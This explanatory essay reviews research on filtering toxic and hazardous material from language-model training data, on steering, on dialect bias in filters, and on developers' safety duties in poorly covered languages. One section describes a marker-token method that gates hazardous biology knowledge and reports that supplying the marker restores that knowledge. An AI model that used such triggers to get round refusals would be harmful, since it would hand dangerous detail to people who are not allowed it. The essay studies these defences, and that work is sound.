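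The researchers' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other one, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. When entanglement is high, pushing a model away from toxicity also pushes it away from something unrelated, such as a topic or a style.

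The researchers tested the idea in a tiny model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions. A rare pattern was highly entangled with others, but became less so as they added examples of it. They suspect that filtering the training data makes toxicity a rare, entangled pattern like this one.

To look for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of the model's attention heads. Attention heads are components that relate the words of a text to one another. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but the toxic data also produced more heads with unusually high accuracy. Those heads matter for steering, a technique that shifts the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes.

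The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, at three strengths of steering. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API and are shown here from 0 to 100. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Steering | 4chan share | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, web-text prompts | Prediction loss |
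|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every strength, which is the result behind the paper's title. But medium and strong steering also harmed its general ability more than the clean model's, so a fairer comparison is between models with similar prediction loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering. Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts and slightly more toxic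 on the others. Its advantage is most convincing with weak steering, where it was less toxic on both sets of prompts with almost no extra loss.

Toxicity after steering rose again once the share of toxic data passed about 10%, although it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues do not recommend a share as high as 25% and tell developers to find the right amount by experiment, since it may depend on the size of the model and its training data.

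They also tried two more widely used kinds of later training. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the toxic data helped only a little. Toxicity on the web-text prompts fell from 28.0 with clean pretraining to 25.8 with 10% 4chan text. The drop was much larger, from 29.7 to 13.0, with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. So the benefit depends heavily on how a developer trains the model's conduct afterwards.

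### Marking hazardous sentences

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (July 2026) apply the same reasoning to hazardous knowledge. They call their method Token Inoculation and describe its principle as "conditioning, not suppression". In a field such as virology, dangerous and useful facts share a vocabulary, so a model that learns only to refuse tends to refuse harmless questions too. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to withhold.

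The method starts from a finished model. A program gives each sentence in a set of biology papers a hazard score, based on whether its wording is closer to descriptions of laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. It places a special marker before sentences that score above a threshold, about 40% of the sentences in the main experiment, and the model continues its pretraining on the marked text. The researchers then train the model on hazardous questions, teaching it to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker to the public, so users should see only refusals.

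The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, on the WMDP-Bio test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Its average accuracy on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training, which used the same refusals but never taught the answers, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9% but also lowered average accuracy on general knowledge and ordinary biology to 47.9%.

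When the models had to write answers in their own words, the new method refused 88% of hazardous questions and 30% of ordinary virology questions. Plain refusal training refused 95% and 48%. Lee and colleagues measure the precision of refusals as

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The figures above give scores of 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training. However, at least one of three AI judges found usable dangerous detail in 6.9% of answers after Token Inoculation, compared with 3.5% after plain refusal training.

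Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%, so that some models kept more hazardous knowledge than others. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more of it refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This moderately supports the idea that a model needs knowledge of dangerous material to refuse it well.

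The protection works only while the company keeps control of the model. When the researchers supplied the marker, accuracy on the hazardous test returned to 80.4%, so the model still contained all the knowledge. They do not consider attacks by people who hold the weights, and they say a public release would also need other defences. They compared their method with refusal training and with attempts to make a finished model forget, but not with a model that had never seen the material. The experiments therefore do not show that marking is better than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues designed for published weights.

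### Whose language the filters remove

Another objection to filtering is that it may be unfair to the people it is supposed to protect, because it may delete their speech and harmless text about them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, two adjusted the model's output during generation, and the fourth generated ten answers and kept the least toxic.

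The researchers measured how well the treated models predicted harmless tweets. One method doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on tweets in the English typical of white Americans. It more than quadrupled perplexity on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, at its strongest setting, raised perplexity on African American English to almost 400 times that on white-aligned English, compared with about three times for the untreated model. Human raters also found that the treated models lost the topic more often when a prompt was in African American English.

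Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups become associated with toxicity. Speakers of African American English may then have to switch to mainstream English to get a decent answer.

These experiments changed the behavior of an already trained model, not its pretraining data. They therefore count just as much against training a model on unfiltered text and correcting its behavior later. If the labels are biased, the model will pick up the bias whether they are used to filter its pretraining data or to correct its behavior afterward.

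*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence about pretraining. It examines the list of rude words that Google's researchers used to clean C4. The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of the excluded documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics, so a word list can also remove scholarly text about the body or sexuality.

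Newer filters have a milder form of the same problem. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English. It also estimated that African American English made up no more than 0.2% of documents in any of twelve English training datasets. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which its developers had selected for educational value. A developer who chooses school-like or scholarly text because it seems safe will probably leave out most informal and minority speech, even without a toxicity filter.

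These percentages call for some caution. Both teams identified African American English with the same classifier, which was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues had three speakers of the dialect check texts it had found in C4, and the speakers confirmed features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. The 42% figure therefore includes both real dialect and text that only shares some of its vocabulary.

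### How supporters of filtering reply

Supporters of filtering can accept much of this criticism and still blame the tools rather than filtering itself. The C4 word list was written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it matches words regardless of context. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it on web text, it removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in every group they studied. Among Western women, the word lists and classifiers removed mentions of pornographic actors more often than those of any other occupation, so part of the gap between women and men reflects what the filters were meant to catch.

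The removed text may also represent a dialect's speakers poorly. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 word list did remove many texts that three speakers of African American English considered inappropriate or stereotyped. Even among the dialect texts that remained, the speakers judged that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes and that about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers disagreed too much about stereotypes for the exact share to be reliable, but keeping everything would preserve many caricatures. Deas and colleagues would rather have developers work with the dialect's speakers to choose better sources, and they warn that collecting more text without consent could put speakers' privacy at risk.

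To recognize abuse, a developer could train a separate guard model, which checks requests and answers, on plenty of toxic text and still filter the main model's training data. This costs more and, like any screening, works only while the company runs the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can also leave out the steering that Li and colleagues used, and would then have a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

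A compromise is to keep the text but label it. Arnett and colleagues, for example, added content warnings to mildly toxic historical passages. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that label every training text for toxicity and later prompt the model for non-toxic text. Both roughly halved toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts, but on the web-text prompts they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Labeling keeps the language in the data, but a classifier that misjudges a dialect will mislabel it.

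### When the later training never comes

The models in the toxicity experiments were small even for their time, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest that Lee and colleagues used had 14 billion. Larger models may learn what abuse is from far fewer examples, which would weaken the case for adding more. The toxicity scores also have the weakness noted for Welbl and colleagues, because Longpre and colleagues used the same classifier for filtering and scoring, and Li and colleagues also used it for scoring.

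All of these tests were in English, but the argument depends on a second step that someone would have to repeat for every language. Steering needs a direction that separates toxic from harmless text, which Li and colleagues found using thousands of hand-labelled English examples. Token Inoculation uses English keywords to find hazardous sentences and English questions to teach refusals. Either method might carry over to Telugu or Somali, since models share some of what they learn between languages, but none of these experiments tested that.

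If steering does not carry over to other languages, speakers of those languages get the unsteered model. In the English experiment, training on 10% 4chan text without steering raised toxicity on web-text prompts from 31.2 to 46.1, the worst result in the table. Developers may also create this situation unintentionally. A model trained on the unfiltered Somali collection described earlier will learn from whatever abuse it contains, whether or not anyone later trains it to avoid such text in Somali.

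The case for leaving harmful text in is therefore strongest for a company that keeps its weights private and trains and tests the model's behavior in each language it offers. If nobody has planned that work, a lenient filter checked by fluent speakers seems safer. The model would be slightly worse at recognizing harmful text, judging by the English results, but it would be less toxic if it received no further training.

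## Opposing views on what developers owe users in less protected languages

Researchers disagree about who should plan and pay for safety training and testing in less protected languages. A developer may know that its model can converse in a language in which nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests or tested whether it does. The developer could withhold the model, publish it with a warning, or do the training and testing first. Each choice benefits some people and disadvantages others.

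### Who gains and who bears the risk

People described in the training data gain nothing from a release and may lose their privacy. That risk is lower when the data contain little personal information. A lack of offensive content helps them only if that content would have been about them.

Users of well-covered languages, especially English, need clean data least because developers have usually also trained and tested the model in their language. Users of poorly covered languages have few other tools, so they have more to gain from a model's release. Clean data may spare them some insults, but the model can still politely give them dangerous advice. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that such failures disproportionately harm communities that are already marginalised.

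People targeted by abuse in less protected languages may never use the model themselves, while someone else asks it for threats or rumours about them. Clean training data might make the abuse cruder, but these people depend mainly on the model refusing or a moderator noticing the abuse, and both require work in the language used.

A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a service on someone else's model, gets an ability it could not have afforded to create, but has to answer to its users when something goes wrong. The developer gains users, reputation or income. Writing a note about inoffensive data takes the developer almost no effort, and the note may protect the developer more than it protects anyone else, because it shows that the developer thought about the problem.

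To compare the arguments, suppose a small health charity in northern Nigeria wants to answer text messages about pregnancy, malaria and vaccines in Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. The charity employs one programmer and a few Hausa-speaking nurses. It has found a capable model whose developers say its training data contain little offensive content. The charity mainly fears that the model will give a wrong dose or reply badly to a teenager who mentions suicide, and the developers' statement has no bearing on either risk.

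### Release as a benefit

Supporters of wide release begin with how few language models many speakers have now. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) compares the number of models available online for each language with its number of speakers. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, has ten models, and Chittagonian, with about 13 million, has one. Breton has roughly 200,000 speakers and as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million. The fitted trend implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. These counts don't measure quality, and people can also use general models that do not list their language, but the counts still make it hard to argue that the market will soon serve everyone.

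Most participants in the study behind *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) welcomed technology for their own languages. A developer who withholds a model because it might harm speakers is deciding for them, and they might well have chosen differently.

Supporters add that the model's developer is often the wrong party to build the safeguards. Microsoft's *Phi 4 mini instruct*, a model card (a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses and limits), calls wider availability across languages important and acknowledges that the model has safety gaps. It says that developers who deploy the model will be "better positioned to test for performance or safety gaps" in their own language and culture. This is plausible, since the charity's nurses would know whether an answer about malaria is correct and whether its wording would shame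 an unmarried pregnant woman. A software company's red team (people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault) would probably miss the problem with the wording.

Local repairs also need access to the model's weights. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds the attention heads most responsible for harmful answers in a given language and adjusts only those, about 3% of the model's parameters. It improved safety in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and they recommend it to researchers with little computing power. Outsiders could not use it on a model that a company keeps private, and LangBridge also needed published models.

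The weak point is the assumption that local developers will do the work. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 test datasets in 219 languages and found only about 25 instances of a dataset testing safety or toxicity in a particular language, almost all in better-resourced languages. The charity would therefore have to write many of its own test questions, and its only programmer would have to build any screening the tests showed was needed. If the charity ran out of time or money, it would have the model without the safeguards that were supposed to justify the release.

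The claim that withholding a model leaves speakers with nothing also depends on whether similar models are available. If the charity can download one from another company, a new release would help it little, but withholding that release would also prevent little harm.

The benefits also do not reach everyone who bears the risk. If someone uses the model to write threats in Hausa, the woman who receives them gains nothing from the charity's advice line and cannot add a safeguard. The argument is therefore strong for giving the charity the weights to experiment with, but much weaker for opening the service to the public before anyone has tested it.

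### Tested protection as a duty

Banerjee and colleagues want multilingual safety to be "a core requirement—not an add-on" and describe it as a matter of fairness and participation. They complain that organisations in poorer countries often use models off the shelf, with safety filters designed in English and checked on widely spoken languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

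The moral argument resembles the ordinary idea of a duty of care, that someone who invites others to rely on a product should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Researchers have repeatedly found that models refuse harmful requests less often in poorly covered languages, so a developer who advertises Hausa support can foresee such failures. The developer also knows what safety training the model received, while users see only fluent text. It seems unfair for the developer to benefit from Hausa-speaking users and leave them to discover the faults.

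Yong and colleagues also recommend reporting how safe a multilingual model is in its worst language, as well as on average, and making sure that models meet basic safety thresholds in every language. Researchers usually report average safety, which can hide a dangerous result in one language. On a test in ten languages, the early chatbot Vicuna scored 69 out of 100 for harmlessness on average but 18 in Bengali.

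Supporters disagree about how much protection is enough. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls for explicit guarantees of equal performance or fairness across languages. Equality is a demanding standard, and an odd one on its own, since a developer could meet it by making the English version worse. A minimum standard for every language a developer offers seems easier to defend. It would let English remain somewhat better while ruling out a result like Vicuna's in Bengali.

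Banerjee and colleagues would also let local people help decide what counts as harm. They describe a test covering 11 cultures, in which annotators judged answers insensitive or harmful even though the models scored as safe on ordinary toxicity measures. Training on the preferences of people from those cultures then substantially reduced such answers. They also warn that factual corrections in English often fail to reach other languages, so a developer who fixes dangerous medical advice in English would have to check the correction in Hausa too. On this view, the duty lasts as long as the developer keeps changing the model.

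Deciding when a developer has offered a language is hard. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the term "incidental multilingualism" for unplanned language ability that a model picks up from uneven web data. A duty covering every language a model happened to learn would prevent a university team from publishing a model until it had tested them all. But if the duty covered only advertised languages, a company could avoid it by deleting Hausa from a list while the model still answered in Hausa.

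In the charity's case, if the developer promotes the model for Hausa, it seems clear that it should first have had fluent speakers test the model, including on medical questions and self-harm. If the developer never mentioned Hausa, most of the duty passes to the charity, because the charity is inviting Hausa speakers to rely on the model. The charity has far less money, but it only needs to test one language and a few medical topics. A strict testing rule could still harm the people it is meant to help. If testing costs more than a company expects to earn from Hausa, the company may remove the language and leave the charity with a worse model.

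### Saying what was tested

A third view holds that what developers owe users depends on what they claim about a model. On this view, they may release it in any condition, as long as they say which languages they support and which they have and have not tested for safety. Yong and colleagues want much more testing, but they also ask for disclaimers for languages in which a model has had no safety training, so that speakers can make an informed decision.

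Small teams can easily meet this requirement. Yoon and colleagues could have done so in *LANGBRIDGE* with a sentence saying that they had not tested the finished models for safety in any language. The requirement also stops readers from inferring more than the developer knows. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) recommends that a developer who makes a safety claim about a particular language state how much data there is in that language, where it came from and whether anyone verified it. A model card that mentions evaluation "across 14 languages" leaves all of this out.

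The label would need to define "supported". Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish the languages a model lists when asked, those it can write recognisable text in, and those it can reliably do useful work in. They asked five leading models for a list of their languages, wording the question in 20 different ways. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, listed between one and 183 languages, depending on the wording. After the researchers checked a sample sentence in each language, English was the only one confirmed in every list.

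The models also rarely declined tasks they could not do. Mukherjee and colleagues gave them writing, translation and programming tasks in about 200 languages and explicitly allowed them to refuse. The models typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks, but their answers were correct much less often. The researchers therefore want developers to publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model and have the model decline requests in other languages. The charity cannot rely on asking the model whether it knows Hausa, and a patient cannot tell from a confident reply that the developer never tested the model in that language.

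In practice, labels inform deployers. The charity would learn that Hausa was untested and could look for another model or start testing. The pregnant woman who sends a text message would learn this only if the charity told her, and a warning that the answer may be wrong wouldn't help her judge whether it is. A label does nothing for the target of a threatening message. A developer could also mark Hausa "untested" every year and meet the requirement without ever testing it. Labelling is probably the least any developer owes, but without a further duty it could make neglect seem acceptable.

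### What model cards ask of other developers

Mukherjee and colleagues state that no major provider lists its official languages in model cards or release notes, but some do. Meta's card for *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, a model released in April 2025, names 12 supported languages, although pretraining included about 200. Meta considers use in any other language out of scope, but it allows developers to fine-tune the model (train it further) for more languages and makes them responsible for doing so "in a safe and responsible manner".

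Meta's model card *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (December 2024) warns that the model may produce text in languages that do not meet Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. Meta "strongly" discourages conversation in unsupported languages unless the developer has fine-tuned the model and added system controls. Earlier that year, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* said the company had not safety tuned Llama 3.1 for languages beyond the eight it listed.

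Google DeepMind is less specific. Its 2026 model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, mentions "multilingual support in over 140 languages" and "out-of-the-box support for 35+ languages" without naming any of them. It reports major safety improvements but gives no separate results for any language. The card for the previous generation, *Gemma 3 270M*, at least stated that the safety evaluations had used only English prompts. The newer card has no such statement, so a reader cannot tell whether the testing has improved.

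| Model | Supported languages | Is Hausa listed? | What the card reports about safety testing by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, Meta | 12 | No | The red team included multilingual specialists; no results by language |
| Llama 3.3, Meta | 8 | No | The red team included multilingual specialists; other languages may miss the safety thresholds |
| Phi-4-mini, Microsoft | 23 | No | The red team tested eight languages |
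| Gemma 4 31B, Google DeepMind | "35+" | No languages named | Overall results only |

A model can officially support a language without much safety testing in it. For this release, Microsoft's red team tested Phi-4-mini in eight languages and did not try 15 others that the model supports, although Microsoft also used multilingual safety benchmarks. The red team found that prompts drawing on a particular culture could still lead to harmful output. Phi-4-mini's training data include a lot of educational text and synthetic "textbook-like" material, so they resemble academic material more closely than most training data do. Microsoft still tells developers to expect safety gaps between languages.

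These cards combine labelling with the argument that local developers are best placed to protect local users. Following the cards would take those developers a lot of work. To follow the Llama 3.3 card, the charity would have to collect Hausa training examples, fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters, add screening that works in Hausa and test the result. Meta offers free tools, including the guard model Llama Guard, but the charity would still have to find out how well they work in Hausa. Getting permission is easier, since Meta repeats in its published answers to developers that they may fine-tune for other languages if they follow its licence and use policy.

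The licence for Llama 3.3 moves the risk in the same direction. Meta supplies the model "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate. Its use policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, so the charity would need to keep the service within what its nurses may lawfully do. The policy also forbids deployers from hiding "known dangers" from the people who use their system. This rule does not cover dangers that nobody has tested for, so a careless charity would have less to disclose than one whose nurses had spent a month finding faults.

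The warnings may also have little effect on the model itself. Meta suggests an opening instruction for Llama 4 that lists its 12 languages and tells the model to answer in whichever language the user writes. With this instruction, the model would probably answer Hausa questions in Hausa. Microsoft releases Phi-4-mini under the permissive MIT licence and notes that nothing in the card restricts that licence. Its advice to assess the model carefully before using it for health questions is therefore not binding.

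### Published weights and hosted services

A company that runs a model on its own computers can do more for users than one that publishes the weights, so it arguably owes them more. It can screen answers, refer someone who asks about suicide in Hausa to a local helpline, and correct a fault for everyone at once. It also knows which languages people use. If thousands of people write to it in Hausa every day, it cannot call that use unexpected, even if Hausa is not on its list of supported languages.

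A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these powers. Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, has reported nearly 950,000 downloads of Llama 3.3 in a single month, and Meta cannot track who uses each copy or in which language. The developer's duties therefore fall mainly before release: choosing the data, doing what safety training it can, testing the languages it intends to promote and describing the rest honestly. It can still publish corrections afterwards, but it cannot make anyone install them.

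Users are still owed a duty when a model's weights are published, because the charity that runs the model becomes its host. The charity can then read samples of the conversations, with the patients' consent, and have a nurse approve risky answers before they are sent. If it rents access to a company's service instead, it shares the duty with the company, because the company controls the model and the charity knows the patients. However, people who ask about pregnancy or HIV may not want anyone to read their messages.

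Hosting also lets a developer follow Mukherjee and colleagues' advice and refuse unsupported languages. That would protect Hausa speakers from untested answers by excluding them from the service. Many would presumably write in English or use a translation program instead, and understand the reply less well. People normally use models in languages that aren't officially supported. When several governments' AI safety institutes tested two models for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), one officially supported only English but could also work in other languages.

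### Who decides for a language

All three views so far leave the main decisions to the developer, who releases, tests or labels the model. Some researchers think speakers of these languages should have a say earlier, during data collection. They often appeal to linguistic justice, the idea that people should not be worse off because of the language they speak. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) argues that developers who want to include the languages of marginalised cultures must consider the communities' needs, human rights and histories of subordination. It compares mistaking internet text for the language itself to mistaking a map for the territory.

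*Power to the People?* (2022) describes how the Māori of New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days in 2018, for a project called Te Hiku. They then had to stop companies from obtaining the recordings. They feared that people with no connection to the language would build the tools that shaped its future, and they insisted that Māori should build any technology based on the recordings and benefit directly from it.

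Researchers can accept such terms and still do their work. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes a team that collected all its data with the Māori community and asked for feedback at every step. The team placed the data under the Kaitiakitanga licence, which treats researchers as guardians of what they collect. The database is academic material, since researchers made it for research. If a developer stated that a model's data came "primarily from academic sources", readers could not tell from that whether the developer had respected the licence's terms.

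A community that keeps control of its data by withholding it from large companies may get worse tools. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) finds this tension in three sets of Indigenous data principles. Communities want authority over their language data, and they also want technology that could help revive their languages. The paper identifies four shared concerns: respect for different values, long-term relationships, shared control and a fair distribution of benefits. Participants in the translation study similarly welcomed the technology and strongly wanted to help build it.

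These ideas are harder to apply to Hausa. Its speakers live in several countries and have no single body that could grant or refuse permission for all of them. The people most likely to speak for a large community may also be poor judges of what harms its weaker members, such as women or religious minorities. As a more modest step, the charity could pay patients and midwives to help write the test questions, let them reject answers they find degrading, and keep control of the recorded conversations so that no company can train on them without permission. None of this would prove the model safe, but it would give the people at risk some influence before the service opens.

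### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a benefit to many speakers can justify a serious harm to a few. But much of it would shrink if people agreed on certain facts, most importantly how far protection carries over from one language to another. If clean data and English safety training already make a model reasonably safe in Hausa, developers could easily meet a duty to provide tested protection, and wide release would carry little extra risk. If they don't, a developer who relies on them is leaving the charity with an unsolved problem.

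The case for release depends on how many deployers add safeguards in the local language, how well those safeguards work, and what speakers would have used if the developer had withheld the model. The case for a duty to test depends on how much fluent testers cost in each language, and on whether companies would pay for them or drop the language. The case for labelling depends on whether deployers change their plans when a model card marks a language as "untested", and on whether users see any warning.

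## How much offensive and personal content academic text contains

Researchers have counted offensive words, email addresses and phone numbers in large collections of research papers. For English papers, the counts mostly support the claim that academic data contain relatively little offensive content. The evidence that they contain little personal information is weaker, because the usual tools recognise only a few kinds.

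### Offensive words in papers and web pages

The broadest comparison, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), examined ten collections of mostly English text that developers had used to train models. Two of them, S2ORC and its cleaned version peS2o, consist of research papers.

The researchers looked for toxic language using a word list that separated possibly offensive terms for minorities, harmless terms for minorities, and other possibly offensive terms. They also ran each sentence through a simple classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. A document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence in it. The table shows six of the ten collections.

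| Collection | Median length in tokens | Documents flagged by word list | Documents flagged by classifier | Offensive terms for minorities, per million tokens | Other offensive terms, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o (papers) | 4,582 | 17.0% | 9.6% | 1.1 | 135 |
| S2ORC (papers) | 4,538 | 16.6% | 10.5% | 1.6 | 134 |
| OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) | 634 | 13.8% | 16.5% | 19.2 | 458 |
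| OSCAR (web) | 423 | 9.0% | 9.6% | 18.7 | 495 |
| English mC4 (web) | 397 | 0.15% | 6.1% | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| C4 (web, filtered by word list) | 227 | 0.01% | 5.8% | 1.0 | 0.0003 |

Counting documents with the word list makes research papers look worse than any of the web collections. By token count, however, OpenWebText contains more than three times as many general offensive terms as peS2o, a collection of research papers, and almost 18 times as many offensive terms for minorities.

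Much of the difference comes from the length of the documents. A typical paper is about seven times as long as a typical OpenWebText page, so it has far more chances to contain a listed word. If listed words occurred at random at a rate of r per token, the probability that a document of n tokens contained at least one would be

P = 1 − e^(−rn)

By this calculation, a typical paper has a 46% chance of containing at least one general offensive term, and a typical OpenWebText page has a 25% chance. An OpenWebText page as long as the paper would have an 88% chance. The real shares are lower because offensive words cluster. Most papers contain none, and those that contain any have about four on average. Still, the calculation shows how a collection of long documents can look worse than a collection of short ones that use offensive words much more often.

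Document length also distorts the classifier's results. If the classifier wrongly flagged one sentence in every 2,000, a paper of 180 sentences would have a 9% chance of containing a false alarm, which is close to the 9.6% of peS2o that it flagged. A C4 page of nine sentences would have a chance of less than 0.5%. Without the classifier's error rate on scientific prose, we can't tell how much of the 9.6% was flagged correctly.

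C4 had already been cleaned with Google's list of rude words, so a search with a similar list finds only 47 general offensive terms in its 154 billion tokens. The classifier, which doesn't depend on either list, still flagged 5.8% of C4's pages. The papers in peS2o contain many more rude words than this filtered web text, but offensive terms for minorities, some of which survived the cleaning, are about as rare in both.

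Papers also mention minorities less often, which could explain part of their advantage over OpenWebText. But the difference in tone seems real, because peS2o has one offensive term for about every 560 harmless ones, while OpenWebText has one for about every 90.

A paper can use a word on the list without insulting anyone. A study of sexual health has to name acts and body parts, a linguist may print a slur to explain its history, and a computer scientist may reproduce abusive comments that a program is meant to detect. All of these count as matches. Training on such a paper still exposes a model to the slur, but usually alongside discussion that does not endorse it.

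For *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,565 research papers on how to word requests to AI models. They warn in their datasheet that some of the papers, on ways of tricking a model into ignoring its instructions, "may contain offensive content including racism and sexism". They give no count, so the warning does not contradict the claim that such content is relatively rare, but it does show that people who know a set of papers well may not assume it is free of such content.

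### Training a model without academic text

Longpre and colleagues used the Pile to test what a model learns from its training text, which word counts don't measure. They sorted the Pile's sources into nine groups, left out one group at a time, and trained a new model on the rest. They then ran the same tests as in their filtering experiments, measuring each model's toxic output and how well it recognized toxic text.

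| Group removed | Share of data removed | Change in recognition of toxicity | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts | Change in overall toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 88.9% | 45.4% | – |
| Academic | 12.9% | 0.0 | 86.5% | 46.4% | −1.2 |
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 14.9% | −0.2 | 87.6% | 46.3% | −0.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | 87.4% | 43.5% | −6.2 |
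| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.5 | 88.0% | 42.1% | −5.2 |
| General web crawl | 26.9% | −1.9 | 87.8% | 46.2% | −2.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4 | 89.0% | 49.4% | +4.2 |

The "academic" group holds preprints in mathematics, computer science, physics and philosophy, and summaries of research grants. Removing it left recognition unchanged and lowered overall toxic output by only 1.2 points. Removing books, which contain about half as much text, lowered it by 6.2 points. Removing PubMed made almost no difference, so medical vocabulary, which a word list may flag, does not seem to make a model abusive.

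Removing academic papers from the training data slightly reduced toxic output, so the experiment doesn't show that academic text makes a model less toxic. If papers had diluted the abuse in the other sources, removing them should have increased toxicity, as removing Wikipedia apparently did. The most likely explanation is that papers add little abuse and also do little to counteract what a model learns elsewhere. Adding academic data to a model pretrained on the web, as Yoon and colleagues did in some versions of LangBridge, therefore probably won't make the model's output less toxic.

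Differences this small may also be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once. The overall score appears to average the percentage changes on three tests, which are the two in the table and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. Most of the fall for books comes from the third test, where the share of toxic answers dropped from 4.6% to 4.0%, but the margins of error are 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the two ranges overlap. A change of 1.2 in the overall score is probably indistinguishable from zero. Every model in the comparison trained mostly on other kinds of text, so the results cannot show how a model trained only on papers would behave.

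The result for books still matters for academic material because textbooks are books. Longpre and colleagues found that books also had the most personal information of any group in the Pile. They grouped text by the collection it came from, which does not always show what kind of text it is. For example, Elazar and colleagues report that the longest document in the Pile is an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences, and it belongs to one of the book collections. Data described as "academic" may or may not include such a work.

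### Email addresses and phone numbers

Elazar and colleagues looked for personal information by searching for strings shaped like email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They checked up to 100 matches of each type by hand in each collection, then multiplied the total number of matches by the share that was real. The next table shows their estimates divided by the size of each collection.

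| Collection | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers per million tokens | Email addresses per 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o (papers) | 9.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| S2ORC (papers) | 10.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| OpenWebText | 47 | 69 | 4.5 |
| C4 | 50 | 128 | 2.1 |
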